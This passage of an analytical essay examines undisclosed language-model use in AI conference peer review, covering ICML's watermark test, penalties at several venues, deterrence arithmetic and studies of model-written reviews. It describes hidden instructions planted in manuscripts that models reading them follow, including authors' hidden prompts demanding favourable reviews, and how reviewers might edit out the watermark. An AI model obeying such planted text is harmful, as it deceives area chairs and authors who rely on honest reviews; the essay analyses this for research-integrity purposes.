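ICLR asked authors who had received such a review to send their area chairs a confidential message with proof, and used its detection software only as a first filter. The organisers expected to finish within one to two weeks and promised a public report on the rejected papers and irresponsible reviewers.

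This procedure protects reviewers from being punished solely because a detector flagged their reviews, but it takes a lot of expert time. Pangram labelled 15,899 of that year's reviews as fully AI-generated. If ICLR had passed all of them to area chairs, the chairs would have had to check them for factual errors within two weeks. At ICML, a person only had to look at the matches and see whether the reviewer was talking about the watermark.

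For 2027, ICLR may also punish a substantial mismatch between a reviewer's original assessment and the final review, even without finding a factual error. It may reject all the reviewer's papers and restrict their submissions to future conferences. The restriction can affect even someone with nothing under review, so it would allow ICLR to penalize people like the 108 ICML violators who kept their papers. ICLR's rule also covers area chairs, as ICML's ethics rules do.

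The computational linguistics conferences have concentrated on reviewers who do not do the work. From the January 2026 round, ACL Rolling Review's *Announcement for authors and reviewers submitting to January ARR* (2025) required all authors to register as reviewers or area chairs, unless they were already serving as senior area chairs. ACL Rolling Review would automatically reject a paper if its authors did not register or complete their reviewing checklists by the deadline. Reviewers who missed the review deadline could not see the reviews of their own papers, and ACL Rolling Review might also bar them from a later round. Organisers can see a missed deadline in the submission system, so they do not need a detector or a judgement about who wrote the text. The harsher penalty for misusing models at EMNLP 2025 applied only to egregious breaches.

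NeurIPS also hid instructions in its papers in 2026. In its separate track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field, reviewers had to commit to not using AI tools to write their reviews. NeurIPS warned that reviewers and authors who broke their commitments could lose any work they had submitted to the track. The track rejected 178 papers on different grounds, because they showed signs that a model had written them.

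The table compares the penalties. ICML's row lists what the organisers did, and the others list what organisers said they would or might do.

| Venue | Evidence or breach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | Both planted phrases in a review, confirmed by a person | Flagged reviews deleted, 497 papers rejected, 51 reviewers expelled |
| ICLR 2026 | False claims or invented references that an area chair has identified | Rejection of the reviewer's submitted papers |
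| ICLR 2027 | A model's errors, or a mismatch with the reviewer's original assessment | Rejection of all the reviewer's papers, or limits on future submissions |
| ACL Rolling Review, January 2026 | Missing registration, checklist or review | Rejection, loss of access to reviews, possible exclusion from a later round |
| NeurIPS 2026 position papers | Breach of a commitment not to write reviews with AI | Possible rejection of any work submitted to the track |

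In every row that involves rejection, the penalty also affects the reviewer's co-authors. Under the ACL rule, a team could even have its paper rejected because one member forgot to fill in a form, with no misconduct in any review.

Journals and funders have less leverage over reviewers than conferences do. A journal's reviewers often have no manuscript under consideration there for the editor to reject. The editor can discard the report and stop inviting the reviewer, but an unpaid reviewer who is short of time may welcome fewer invitations. A funder has more leverage when its reviewers also apply for its grants. NIH requires its reviewers to sign an agreement not to use generative AI, so it can at least cite a breach of that agreement, as ICML could cite the promise reviewers made on its review form.

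## Is it fair to reject a paper because an author broke a reviewing rule?

ICML's penalty made the fate of a co-written paper depend on how one of its authors behaved as a reviewer, which peer review normally treats as a separate matter. The strongest argument for the penalty is that the reviewer broke a promise. The main objection is that it also punishes co-authors, who promised nothing about anyone else's reviews.

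### The case for the penalty

The reviewers had accepted the rule. Everyone under the ban had asked for it or said that either policy suited them, except the late recruits, who could have declined the invitation. Some had also required the ban for their own papers, and ICML's *LLM Policy* then obliged them to follow it as reviewers. If they gave someone else's paper to ChatGPT, they denied that author the treatment they had required for themselves.

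Reviewers also knew the possible penalty when they affirmed on ICML's review form that they had complied. The reviewers ICML caught had therefore made a false statement as well as used a forbidden tool. Someone who had broken the rule could have told the area chair instead. Agarwal and colleagues defend the penalty because of this breach, and write that the field must most actively protect "our trust in each other".

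Another argument for rejection is reciprocity. A paper at ICML takes up nearly four reviews' worth of other people's time, and its authors are supposed to do similar work in return. One reviewer who had not used a model told Kim and colleagues that they would like their own reviewers to read the paper and form an opinion themselves, so it was only fair to do the same for others. On this view, a conference does not owe a review to someone who will not honestly provide one.

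Organisers also have few other sanctions, because they control little that reviewers value apart from the reviewers' own papers. Reviewers are unpaid, and a bad review does little harm to their reputations because authors never learn their names. Expelling them from the reviewer pool spares them work. ICML gave free registration to the top quarter of its reviewers, but losing the chance of it matters little to those who never expected to get it.

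Nihar Shah, ICML's integrity chair, told The Transmitter that researchers had expressed "overwhelming support" for the strategy because they were tired of reviewers who pasted in model-written text. Shah helped develop the test and gave no figures, so this is weak evidence of opinion across the field.

### Co-authors who could not have known

ICML 2026 had 76,159 authors and 24,661 submissions, so the average paper had at least three authors. If the 497 rejected papers were typical, they had more than 1,000 co-authors besides the nominated reviewers, counting a person once for each paper. These co-authors had no way to check the nominees' reviews, which were confidential.

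Some of the authors who lost papers over a broken reviewing rule were surely students. An author too inexperienced to qualify as a reviewer cannot be the nominated reviewer, so such an author can lose a paper this way only through someone else's conduct. The loss may also hurt students more, since a professor may have ten papers under review and a doctoral student only one. But sometimes the student broke the rule. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, notes that graduate students, postdocs and junior professors do much of the reviewing. A supervisor who loses a paper because of a student's review could at least have discussed the rules with the student beforehand.

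ICML already held co-authors responsible for each other in other cases. Before submissions opened, Agarwal and colleagues warned that if a paper was used to abuse the review process, for example through hidden text asking for praise, ICML might reject every paper by any of its authors, including authors who did not know about the abuse. They said this placed an additional responsibility on group leaders and urged them to work closely with everyone on their papers. Holding group leaders responsible for faults in a paper is reasonable because they can read it before submission, but this reasoning does not apply to their co-authors' reviews, which ICML's rules kept them from seeing.

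A better reply is that a team must provide honest reviews in exchange for having its own paper reviewed. If the team's nominated reviewer does not do so, the paper has not met a condition of entry, and it can be rejected without claiming that the co-authors did anything wrong.

ICML's actions do not fit this reasoning very well, however. It kept most of the other reviews by the people it caught, so a typical nominee still supplied more than three usable reviews, not far short of the 3.8 that a paper received. The team had therefore done most of the reviewing it owed. ICML could also have let the co-authors make up the rest by finding a replacement reviewer, when area chairs urgently needed replacements. Immediate rejection makes more sense as a punishment for the nominee's dishonesty, but then it also punishes the co-authors for something they did not do.

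### Good papers and good reviews

ICML rejected the papers without considering their merit, and would probably have accepted about a quarter of them. Conferences also reject papers for formal faults, however good the research is. Authors can usually submit the paper elsewhere, so rejection usually only delays publication. But co-authors can find and correct a formatting fault before the deadline, and they cannot do the same for a colleague's review because they are not allowed to read it.

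Another objection is that ICML did not judge the quality of the flagged reviews, some of which may have been good. ICML's experiment gives this objection some support. Among papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy, ICML accepted 27.0% of those it randomly moved to the policy banning language models and 26.5% of the others. Letting reviewers use models for reading and polishing therefore seems to have made little difference to decisions. The experiment does not show that reviews delegated entirely to a model are harmless, since both policies forbade them.

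The organisers can reply that the harm is the broken promise, whatever the quality of the review. Authors who required the conservative policy had a right to reviewers who did not use models. But those authors wrote only 7,041 papers. At the average rate, these would have received about 26,700 reviews, roughly half of the 53,000 written under the ban. The other half went to papers whose authors had agreed to limited model use. A reviewer who had a model polish a review of one of those papers broke a promise to the organisers but did nothing the authors had objected to. ICML imposed the same penalty in both cases.

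### The same loss for a paragraph and a whole review

The number of papers a reviewer lost depended on how many they were the nominated reviewer for, not on how much of their reviewing they had delegated to a model. Someone who had a model polish part of one review could lose two papers, while someone who delegated all five reviews might lose one, or none if they were not the nominated reviewer for any paper.

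One defence is that a complete ban is easy to understand and obey. In Nature's *Major conference catches illicit AI use*, Marie Soulière, head of editorial ethics at the publisher Frontiers, stressed the need for clear guidance. ICML's ban was clearer than its permissive policy, which didn't address several common uses. ICML also didn't use the watermark to enforce the permissive policy.

If ICML could not tell whether a reviewer had used a language model to polish a paragraph or to write the whole review, that is a reason for a milder penalty, though it has been offered as another defence of rejection. Imposing a penalty that only a wholly delegated review would deserve means treating every penalised reviewer as if they had delegated the whole review.

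ICML could have used the number of flagged reviews as a rough guide, as it did when it expelled reviewers. If it had rejected papers only when it had flagged more than half of the nominee's reviews, 51 people would have lost at most 102 papers. But a reviewer could then delegate two reviews out of five to a language model without risking their own paper, and the authors who received those two reviews would be no better off.

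### Careless and careful rule-breakers

ICML probably caught between a tenth and a fifth of the reviewers who broke the ban. Those it caught are not innocent just because others escaped. Uneven enforcement is a more serious problem if getting caught depends on luck or skill at avoiding detection rather than on how serious the offence was.

The watermark used at ICML only partly separates serious violations from lesser ones. It is best at catching reviewers who copy a model's review word for word, which is among the worst things a reviewer can do. But it can also catch someone who wrote the review and polished it in a conversation that contained the manuscript, and it misses someone who delegates every judgement to a model and rewords the result. Detection also depends on the chatbot, because some models follow hidden instructions more often than others.

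This problem will probably get worse. Several respondents to the survey by Kim and colleagues praised the watermark but called it "already obsolete", because both reviewers and newer models could get around it. If determined cheats learn to avoid the watermark, a larger share of the reviewers it catches will be people who had not heard of it.

### May organisers do what they forbid authors to do?

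The charge of hypocrisy against ICML is weak, even though it hid instructions in papers after forbidding authors to do so. ICML defines the offence as hiding text to manipulate a model, for instance into writing a favourable review. It also exempted authors whose hidden text only tried to detect model use, so it held authors and organisers to much the same standard.

Sören Auer, the NeurIPS reviewer who at first blamed a paper's authors for the organisers' hidden text, also objected to the test itself. In a post quoted by The Transmitter, he criticised "a trap that presumes bad faith" and wrote that a conference does not build a healthy culture by treating reviewers as suspects. One answer is that ICML tested everyone, so it did not single anyone out. Conferences also check authors in similar ways, but ICML told authors in advance that it would scan their papers for hidden instructions, while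 it did not tell reviewers about the hidden instructions it had added.

The secrecy also affected reviewers who had followed the rules. Some under the permissive policy had used a model only in permitted ways, but unknowingly submitted words that the organisers had chosen. Organisers could address much of Auer's objection by telling reviewers that files may contain tests, without describing the tests.

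### Does the threat deter anyone?

Punishing innocent co-authors could be justified only if the threat prevents enough breaches. A purely self-interested reviewer will break the rule if the benefit to them exceeds the expected loss, $C = pL$, where $p$ is the chance of being caught and $L$ is the loss if caught.

Suppose getting a paper into ICML is worth 400 hours of work to an author, and having a model write all five reviews saves the author 20 hours. An average paper has a 26.6% chance of acceptance, so losing it before the decision is equivalent to losing about 106 hours of work. The next table shows the expected loss for different kinds of conduct. The first two rows are based on the model following the hidden instruction 80% of the time, independently for each paper. The 15% is the middle of the range estimated for ICML, and the 1% is a guess.

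| What the reviewer does | Chance of being caught | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pastes a model's answer into all five reviews | Almost 100% | 106 hours |
| Pastes a model's answer into one review | 80% | 85 hours |
| Breaks the ban in the average way | 15% | 16 hours |
| Knows about the test and edits the model's text | 1% | 1 hour |
| Has a model polish a draft without giving it the paper | 0% | 0 hours |

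The threat should therefore stop the most blatant copying if reviewers know about the test. Those who don't will act as if $p$ were close to zero, and the organisers will catch them without having deterred them.

Wide knowledge of how the test works creates the opposite problem, because reviewers can then pay for safety with a little effort. If editing out the phrases takes $e$ hours and leaves a smaller chance $p'$ of being caught, the expected cost falls to

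$$C = \min(pL,\; e + p'L).$$

If an hour of editing cuts the risk of being caught to 1%, the expected loss from delegating all five reviews drops from 106 hours to about two. The threat of rejection then deters only reviewers who don't know how to evade the test or don't bother to. Organisers would probably deter more reviewers if they announced that they test for model use but changed the method every year.

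The loss also depends on the paper's chance of acceptance. An author whose paper has an 80% chance stands to lose 320 hours, but one whose paper has a 5% chance stands to lose only 20, so the threat of rejection does little to deter people with weak papers. If authors can recover three quarters of the value by publishing elsewhere, all these losses shrink to a quarter. The expected loss from pasting in all five reviews would then be about 27 hours, barely more than the time saved.

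Suppose that the paper has five authors, including the reviewer, who all value it equally. If it is rejected, they lose 532 hours in total, of which the reviewer loses 106 and the other four lose 426. A selfish reviewer is not deterred by the co-authors' 426 hours, which are then wasted. A reviewer who gives each co-author's loss half the weight of their own is deterred as if they alone would lose about 319 hours, three times their actual loss. Collective punishment therefore works best on considerate reviewers, who may need it least. It also gives co-authors a reason to remind their nominee of the rules, though they cannot check whether the nominee obeys.

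A harsh penalty could also discourage reviewers from choosing the policy that bans language models. Zhengzhong Tu of Texas A&M University told Nature that such a penalty "will only demotivate all the reviewers", who would then avoid that policy. In 2026, only about half of the reviews written under ICML's ban were for papers that required it, so ICML could have lost some reviewers from that policy and still had enough for those papers. But if too many switched to the permissive policy, ICML could no longer offer review without models to authors who want it.

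### How sure must organisers be?

The certainty that organisers need depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let $q$ be the probability that an accused reviewer broke the rule, $W$ the harm of punishing an innocent person, and $M$ the harm of letting a guilty one go. Punishment does less harm on average if $(1-q)W < qM$, which means

$$q > \frac{W}{W+M}.$$

If a wrongful penalty is ten times as bad as a missed violation, organisers need to be 91% sure that a violation occurred. If it is a hundred times as bad, they need to be 99% sure. People will disagree about these ratios, but $W$ grows with the penalty, and a wrongful rejection harms every author of the paper.

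The table applies some possible ratios to a flag from the detector Pangram under a polishing-only rule and to a watermark match under a ban. In the earlier examples where people polished 40% of the reviews, about 94% of Pangram's flags were correct if models wrote 20% of the reviews, and about 80% were correct if models wrote 5%.

| Penalty | Assumed $W/M$ | Certainty needed | Detector, 20% model-written | Detector, 5% model-written | Watermark match |
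|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the review | 1 | 50% | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| Suspending the reviewer | 10 | 91% | Enough | Not enough | Enough |
| Rejecting a paper with co-authors | 100 | 99% | Not enough | Not enough | Enough |

Chance matches are so unlikely that the watermark easily meets the strictest standard. Even if clerical errors had produced seven of ICML's 795 flags, more than 99% would still be correct. But a charge that a reviewer had delegated judgement would be less certain.

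NeurIPS rejected papers on weaker evidence in its 2026 position paper track, which required authors to write the text themselves and use AI only for copy-editing or similar changes. The chairs had Pangram classify passages of about 100 words and scored each paper by the share of passages it flagged. They rejected 77 papers that scored at least 90%. They rejected another 79 that scored at least 80% and met a further condition, such as having an author with another rejected submission. They also rejected 22 papers that scored at least 50% and whose authors had denied using AI or had not declared it. A further 123 papers scored between 80% and 90%, and their authors could avoid rejection by producing a version history that showed their own work before and after they used AI.

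The chairs had tested Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT's release, and none scored 50% or more when the detector read its usual, longer passages. A sample of that size can rule out only error rates above about 2%, or 18 of the track's 969 submissions. The chairs also cite audits that put the error rate below 0.1%, and their final thresholds were stricter. But their evidence for papers that a model had polished was a test of each kind of editing on ten short passages. It would be hard to claim 99% certainty from that test, yet the chairs allowed no ordinary appeal for the 178 papers they rejected outright.

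They argue that authors who use AI extensively should keep records, because the research community should not bear the burden of drawing finer distinctions between responsible and irresponsible use. It is reasonable to expect authors to do this for their own paper, but the argument does not work for ICML's co-authors, who could not have kept records of somebody else's reviewing.

The chance to appeal matters even when the evidence is strong. ICLR allowed appeals when it rejected papers for invented references, even though anyone can check whether a reference exists. ICML described no appeal procedure. Hearing from 398 reviewers would have taken some time, but it could have uncovered clerical errors.

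### What could venues do instead?

The mildest response is to delete the flagged review. This protects the reviewed paper's authors from a review that broke the rules, and the reviewer's own co-authors lose nothing. But it doesn't deter reviewers, because the reviewer has already saved the time, and someone else has to redo the review. Suspending the reviewer as well would add little.

Barring the reviewer from submitting papers in later years would hurt more. Some respondents to Kim and colleagues suggested multi-year bans on reviewing or submitting. Such a ban would also affect future co-authors, because it would be dishonest to leave the reviewer off a paper they had contributed to. But if the reviewer told them about the ban before they started the work, these co-authors, unlike ICML's, could plan to publish elsewhere. In that case, a future ban is fairer than rejecting a finished paper.

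Many respondents wanted conferences to stop policing which tools reviewers use and instead hold them accountable for what they submit. They did not necessarily want milder penalties, since one suggestion for poor or clearly model-written reviews was to reject the reviewer's own papers. ICLR followed the same principle of accountability in its 2026 threats over false claims.

However, review quality is hard to judge. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information. At ICML, an extra 1,000 characters was associated with a rise of 0.20 in the standardised score that area chairs gave a paper's reviews, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Reviewers can produce long reviews effortlessly with a language model, so a venue that relied on such ratings might reward the model use it wants to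 discourage.

Missing a serious error does not prove negligence either. In another experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted in a paper. Area chairs can fairly punish reviewers for invented references and plainly false statements, but not every careless review contains them. A quality standard also doesn't help authors who object to having a model read their work, however good the review is.

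Another recurring proposal was that the conference supply a vetted model that logs how reviewers use it. Some respondents wanted it to perform only approved tasks and keep the manuscript private. For reviewers who used this model, organisers could set proportionate penalties, because the logs would show whether a reviewer had asked for help with a sentence or for a list of weaknesses. Every reviewer would also have the same access, including those who cannot afford a good subscription.

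Reviewers could still secretly use a model other than the one supplied. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a study of workers who preferred a commercial tool to the ones their employer had approved. People who intend to break the rules have the most reason to avoid a tool that records them. A supplied model would help honest reviewers stay within the rules, but the venue would still need a way to catch those who break them.

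The survey does not show which of these alternatives most reviewers prefer. Kim and colleagues asked respondents whether their preferred policy would change if reviewers did not fully comply. Of the 723 who answered, 315 said it would not, 29 said it would, and the rest described a policy without saying whether their preference had changed. Difficulty of enforcement was the main theme, but the researchers did not count support for particular penalties.

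Kim and colleagues asked what would help reviewers write good reviews, and the change to the system that respondents mentioned most often was a smaller workload. One respondent described reviewing as "an unpaid tax on doing research". Sara Atito, who found the hidden prompts at NeurIPS, told The Transmitter that people blame reviewers too much because they are "the visible point of failure". Overwork does not excuse a false statement on a review form, but fewer papers per reviewer would reduce the temptation to make one without putting any co-author's work at risk.

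## What does undisclosed use do to the integrity of AI research?

Undisclosed use would damage AI research most directly if it changed which papers conferences accept. Russo Latona and colleagues found signs of this at ICLR 2024, where papers with a model-assisted review were more likely to be accepted. At ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues compared papers randomly assigned to a rule banning reviewers from using language models or a rule allowing limited use, and found almost no difference. Many reviewers used models under both rules, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

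### Scores and acceptance

ICML's organisers randomly chose 1,686 of the papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy and moved them to the conservative one. The other 15,191 stayed under the permissive policy. Because the split was random, the papers in the two groups should have been equally good on average.

| Average result | Moved to the conservative policy | Left under the permissive policy |
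|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of review in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' quality rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Chance could easily explain the differences in acceptance, scores and average confidence. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. Half of the difference in ratings disappeared when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length.

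The random assignment described earlier included only reviewers whose papers all allowed the permissive policy. The organisers put 1,008 of them under the ban and 912 under the permissive policy. Reviewers from both groups reviewed 940 of the same papers, so differences between papers could not affect the comparison. The groups' scores differed by 0.002 points on average, with a margin of error of 0.07. Reviews under the permissive policy were 199 characters longer, but this time area chairs rated both groups about equally.

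Russo Latona and colleagues did not have random assignment, so they used GPTZero's labels to compare model-assisted reviews with other reviews of the same paper. They found that the model-assisted reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. The gap was 0.45 points when another reviewer had given the paper the lowest possible score.

One study estimated the effect on acceptance by matching each paper that had exactly one model-assisted review with a paper that had only human reviews. The matched papers had the same number of reviews and the same scores on all but one of them. Papers with a model-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, and 4.9 points more likely if their other scores averaged between 5 and 6, close to the borderline.

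This method controls for many differences between papers, but not for differences between reviewers. Reviewers who used a model may have been more lenient or less confident than those who did not, and might have given the same scores without the model. Random assignment solves this problem, but the ICML experiment could detect an effect only to the extent that the ban changed what reviewers did.

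Pangram's labels give a rough idea of how much the ban changed model use. Pangram classed 58.8% of the reviews of the moved papers as human-written, compared with 37.0% for papers left under the permissive policy, a difference of about 22 percentage points. An increase of 0.14 points on ICLR's scale corresponds to about 0.08 on ICML's shorter one. If model assistance raised scores as much at ICML as at ICLR, the ban would have lowered the average score by $0.22 \times 0.08$, or less than 0.02 points. The experiment could not have detected such an effect, because the margin of error for the difference in scores was about 0.04 points.

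The acceptance rates are more informative. At 3.8 reviews per paper, a difference of 22 percentage points in the share of model-assisted reviews means about 0.8 more such reviews for each paper under the permissive policy. If each had raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1 points, as estimated for ICLR, the acceptance rate under that policy would have been about 2.6 points higher. It was 0.5 points lower, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points. This is evidence against an effect as large as 3.1 points per review at ICML, though not against a smaller one. The ICLR estimate is also uncertain, with a range of about 0.4 to 5.8 points.

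The type of use may also have differed, since polishing and help with reading, which ICML's permissive policy allowed, need not affect a score.

If reviewers delegate their judgement, which both ICML policies forbade, the effect probably depends on which model they use. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) reports the scores three models gave to 200 accepted and 100 rejected ICLR papers. Claude and OpenAI's model had the same median scores as human reviewers, 6 for accepted papers and 4 for rejected ones. Gemini's medians were 8 and 6. Human reviewers used the whole scale from 0 to 10, but no model gave a 0 or a 10. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) likewise finds that model-aided reviews at ICLR 2024 and 2025 gave middling scores more often than human ones. A reviewer who adopts a model's score without disclosing it may therefore raise a weak paper's score and lower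 an outstanding one's.

### How good are model-written reviews?

Model-written reviews can be very good. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), two Harvard researchers compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 human reviews of 124 manuscripts. The human reviews came from a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to help authors improve drafts before submitting them to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they had received as high or very high.

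The judges were GPT-5.5 and three former journal editors, who did not know which reviews came from a model. King and Worthington report that the judges ranked Claude's review above the human one in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and in every area they assessed. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the editors preferred Claude's review in 26 of 30 judgements. Claude's reviews also made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human ones and invented no sources.

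The computational biologist Heng Li (2026) doubts these results in *Is AI review better than human review?*. Li objects that one model was judging another, when models think alike, and that the editors had not read the papers closely enough to judge the reviews' scientific depth. Two further checks partly answer these objections. Claude's reviews kept their lead when King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in a model's style. GPT-5.5 also still preferred Claude's review in at least 132 of 134 pairs when it was given the manuscript, as Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*. But if the two models share a mistaken idea of what makes a criticism important, neither check would reveal it. The editors' judgments are a more independent test, but they cover only ten pairs of reviews.

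Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at the journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors rated reviews by three models higher than human ones on five of seven criteria. On the website for its Paper Reviewer tool, Carnegie Mellon University describes a study in which expert scientists judged each point in each review separately. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of the papers.

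The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, another major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers added one clearly labelled model-written review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. The system examined each paper's argument, presentation, evaluation, correctness and significance in separate stages, ran code to check calculations, searched the literature, and then criticised and revised its own draft. It produced all the reviews in less than a day, at a cost of under $1 each.

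In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. On the other three criteria, respondents considered the AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues, contain technical errors and make unhelpful suggestions. Among committee members, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught. The survey was voluntary and respondents knew which review was which, so enthusiasm for AI or dislike of it may have influenced the ratings.

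Li also points out that the AAAI authors did not have to answer the AI reviews point by point, as journals usually require. Answering a list of 30 minor criticisms can take days, but authors can easily ignore the list when a response is optional. According to Li, no study has yet tested how AI reviews affect an ordinary review cycle. ICML's experiment took place in an ordinary cycle, but it did not isolate model-written reviews.

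A reviewer who secretly delegates a review to a language model will rarely take as much care as AAAI's organisers. Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in published papers, one at a time, and compared their system with a single request for a review. The full system found 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for the single request. A hurried reviewer who pastes a PDF into a chatbot is doing something similar to the single request.

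The choice of chatbot matters even more. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), researchers planted errors in 15 astrophysics papers and used the same one-sentence prompt to ask three models for a referee report. GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. The gap between the best and worst models was about as large on 15 machine learning papers. Newer models may do better, but an area chair who does not know that a reviewer used a model, let alone which one, cannot tell a thorough check from a superficial one.

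### What does concealment add to the harm?

At AAAI, the model-written review carried a label, gave no score and did not replace a human reviewer. An area chair could use its criticisms and still rely on people to judge the paper. A reviewer who conceals that a model wrote their review misleads the area chair, even if every sentence in it is true, because the area chair counts it as an expert's opinion, usually with a score attached.

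Undisclosed use weakens reviewers' accountability. Authors reply to their reviewers, and area chairs ask reviewers to defend or reconsider their views. A reviewer who never formed the opinion in a review can only defend it by working it out afterwards or by asking the model again. Of the 654 ICML reviewers who had used a model and answered the question, 82.6% told Kim and colleagues that they stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews. About one in six did not say this, even when describing their own reviews. Some respondents who had avoided models called relying on one an "abdication of responsibility".

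Concealment also makes a breach of confidentiality harder to remedy. Authors who don't know that a reviewer uploaded their manuscript cannot ask which service received it or have it deleted. In AI research, the service may belong to a competitor, because the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also publish at these conferences. The upload breaks confidentiality if the venue forbids it. Some fear that a company might also exploit a competitor's unpublished results this way, but this has not been established.

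The best-supported harm is that editors may count one model's opinion several times. Conferences ask several people to review a paper because each may notice something the others miss. Suppose each reading has a 40% chance of catching a serious flaw. Three independent readings then have a $1 - 0.6^3$, or 78%, chance of catching it. If two of the three reviewers paste in the same answer from the same model, there are only two independent readings, and the chance falls to $1 - 0.6^2$, or 64%. If all three do, it is 40%. The area chair sees three reviews in every case, and three reviewers who agree look more convincing than one.

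Models do not give identical answers every time, so the real loss is smaller than in this example. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, measured how far reviews of the same paper repeat each other. A language model listed the problems that each review raised and matched those that were the same. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of problems in two reviews, their overlap is

$$o(A,B) = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{\min(|G_A|, |G_B|)}.$$

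If one review raises five problems, another raises eight, and they share one, the overlap is 20%. At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% in the 2026 reviews to 21.3% in the 2027 reviews. A third review raised an average of 6.12 problems that the other two had missed in 2026, but only 5.46 in 2027, although reviews did not raise fewer problems.

Language models seem to explain part of this increase. Among reviews from 2026 and 2027, two that a text detector had flagged overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Gusev tested whether this was because model-written prose is easier to match. When a model polished or rewrote human reviews from before ChatGPT without changing the points they made, the overlap rose by less than one percentage point. Gusev also checked whether the detector tends to flag reviewers who raise common criticisms anyway.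 Among reviews from 2020 to 2023, those with high detector scores overlapped about as much as the others, or less.

Overlap also rose between unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of these reviewers may have taken ideas from a model and written them up themselves, which no detector can identify. There may be other causes, and Gusev does not claim that model use caused the increase. A flag also does not show that the reviewer concealed anything, since ICLR allows declared use. Still, the rise in overlap is the best evidence so far that authors and area chairs are getting fewer independent opinions than reviews.

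Models also agree with each other about scores more than they agree with humans. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), Baumann, Pei and colleagues report a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different AI reviewers, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. They also studied 8,015 papers at ICLR 2026 that had both human and AI-generated reviews. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher average human score 82% of the time. For scores from AI-generated reviews, the figure is 71%.

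That comparison may make the AI-generated reviews look worse than they are. Most of these papers probably had more human reviews than AI-generated ones, and an average of several scores is more reliable than a single one. Area chairs may also have given less weight to reviews they suspected a model had written. Their decisions are also an imperfect measure of a paper's quality. When NeurIPS had two committees judge some of the same papers in 2021, the results implied that a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

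Baumann and colleagues accept that human review is unreliable but argue that people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when an area chair combines several reviews. Models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of their reviews helps less. An area chair who knows which reviews came from models can allow for this.

### Authors who plant instructions asking for praise

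Some authors have tried to exploit reviewers' secret use of models. In July 2025, news reports revealed that researchers had hidden text in their manuscripts telling any model that read it to write a positive review. Like ICML's watermark, the hidden text works only if a reviewer gives the file to a model.

ICML's 2026 call for papers forbids such instructions, whether or not they affect a review, and the penalty is desk rejection. The instructions are becoming less reliable, since some newer models mostly resisted them in the tests described earlier.

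Baumann and colleagues find that changes unrelated to a paper's science can sway model reviewers. If a reviewer conceals using a model, the area chair has no reason to suspect that such changes influenced the review.

If an author hides an instruction to language models in a paper and a reviewer uses a model without disclosing it, the result can be a favourable review that reflects no human's opinion. The reviewer may not notice, since someone who has not read the paper cannot easily tell that the praise is undeserved. None of the studies of hidden instructions shows how many papers have been accepted this way.

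### Can the field still check claims about AI?

AI researchers build the models that reviewers use and design the tests that measure them. They also rely on conferences such as ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR to check papers about what models can do and how safe they are. Undisclosed use appears to be widespread at these conferences, so a weak claim could pass review after being examined only by a language model.

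Some indirect evidence supports this fear. A paper claiming that a model is safe usually rests on a test, and on an argument that the test measures the danger in question. A reviewer must therefore check the calculations and also judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, a model given a single request for a review found 61% of planted errors in correctness, but only 35% of those in the paper's overall argument and 26% of those concerning its significance. Their full system found 76%, 67% and 45%. Even so, the most common complaint in written comments about AAAI's reviews was that they judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly.

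But these errors were artificial, and the researchers did not report separate results for papers on safety. To show that undisclosed use had let a false safety claim through, someone would have to find such a claim in an accepted paper, then show that its reviewers had relied on a model and would otherwise have caught the mistake. None of the studies of model use in peer review has done this.

Human reviewers miss many errors too, as in the experiment where only one of 79 reviews caught an inserted flaw. GPT-5.5, given detailed instructions, found 81% of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in machine learning papers. The tasks were different, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but they are evidence against the view that AI research would be safer without any help from models. A conference could run such checks openly, give reviewers a list of possible errors, and let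 them decide which ones matter.

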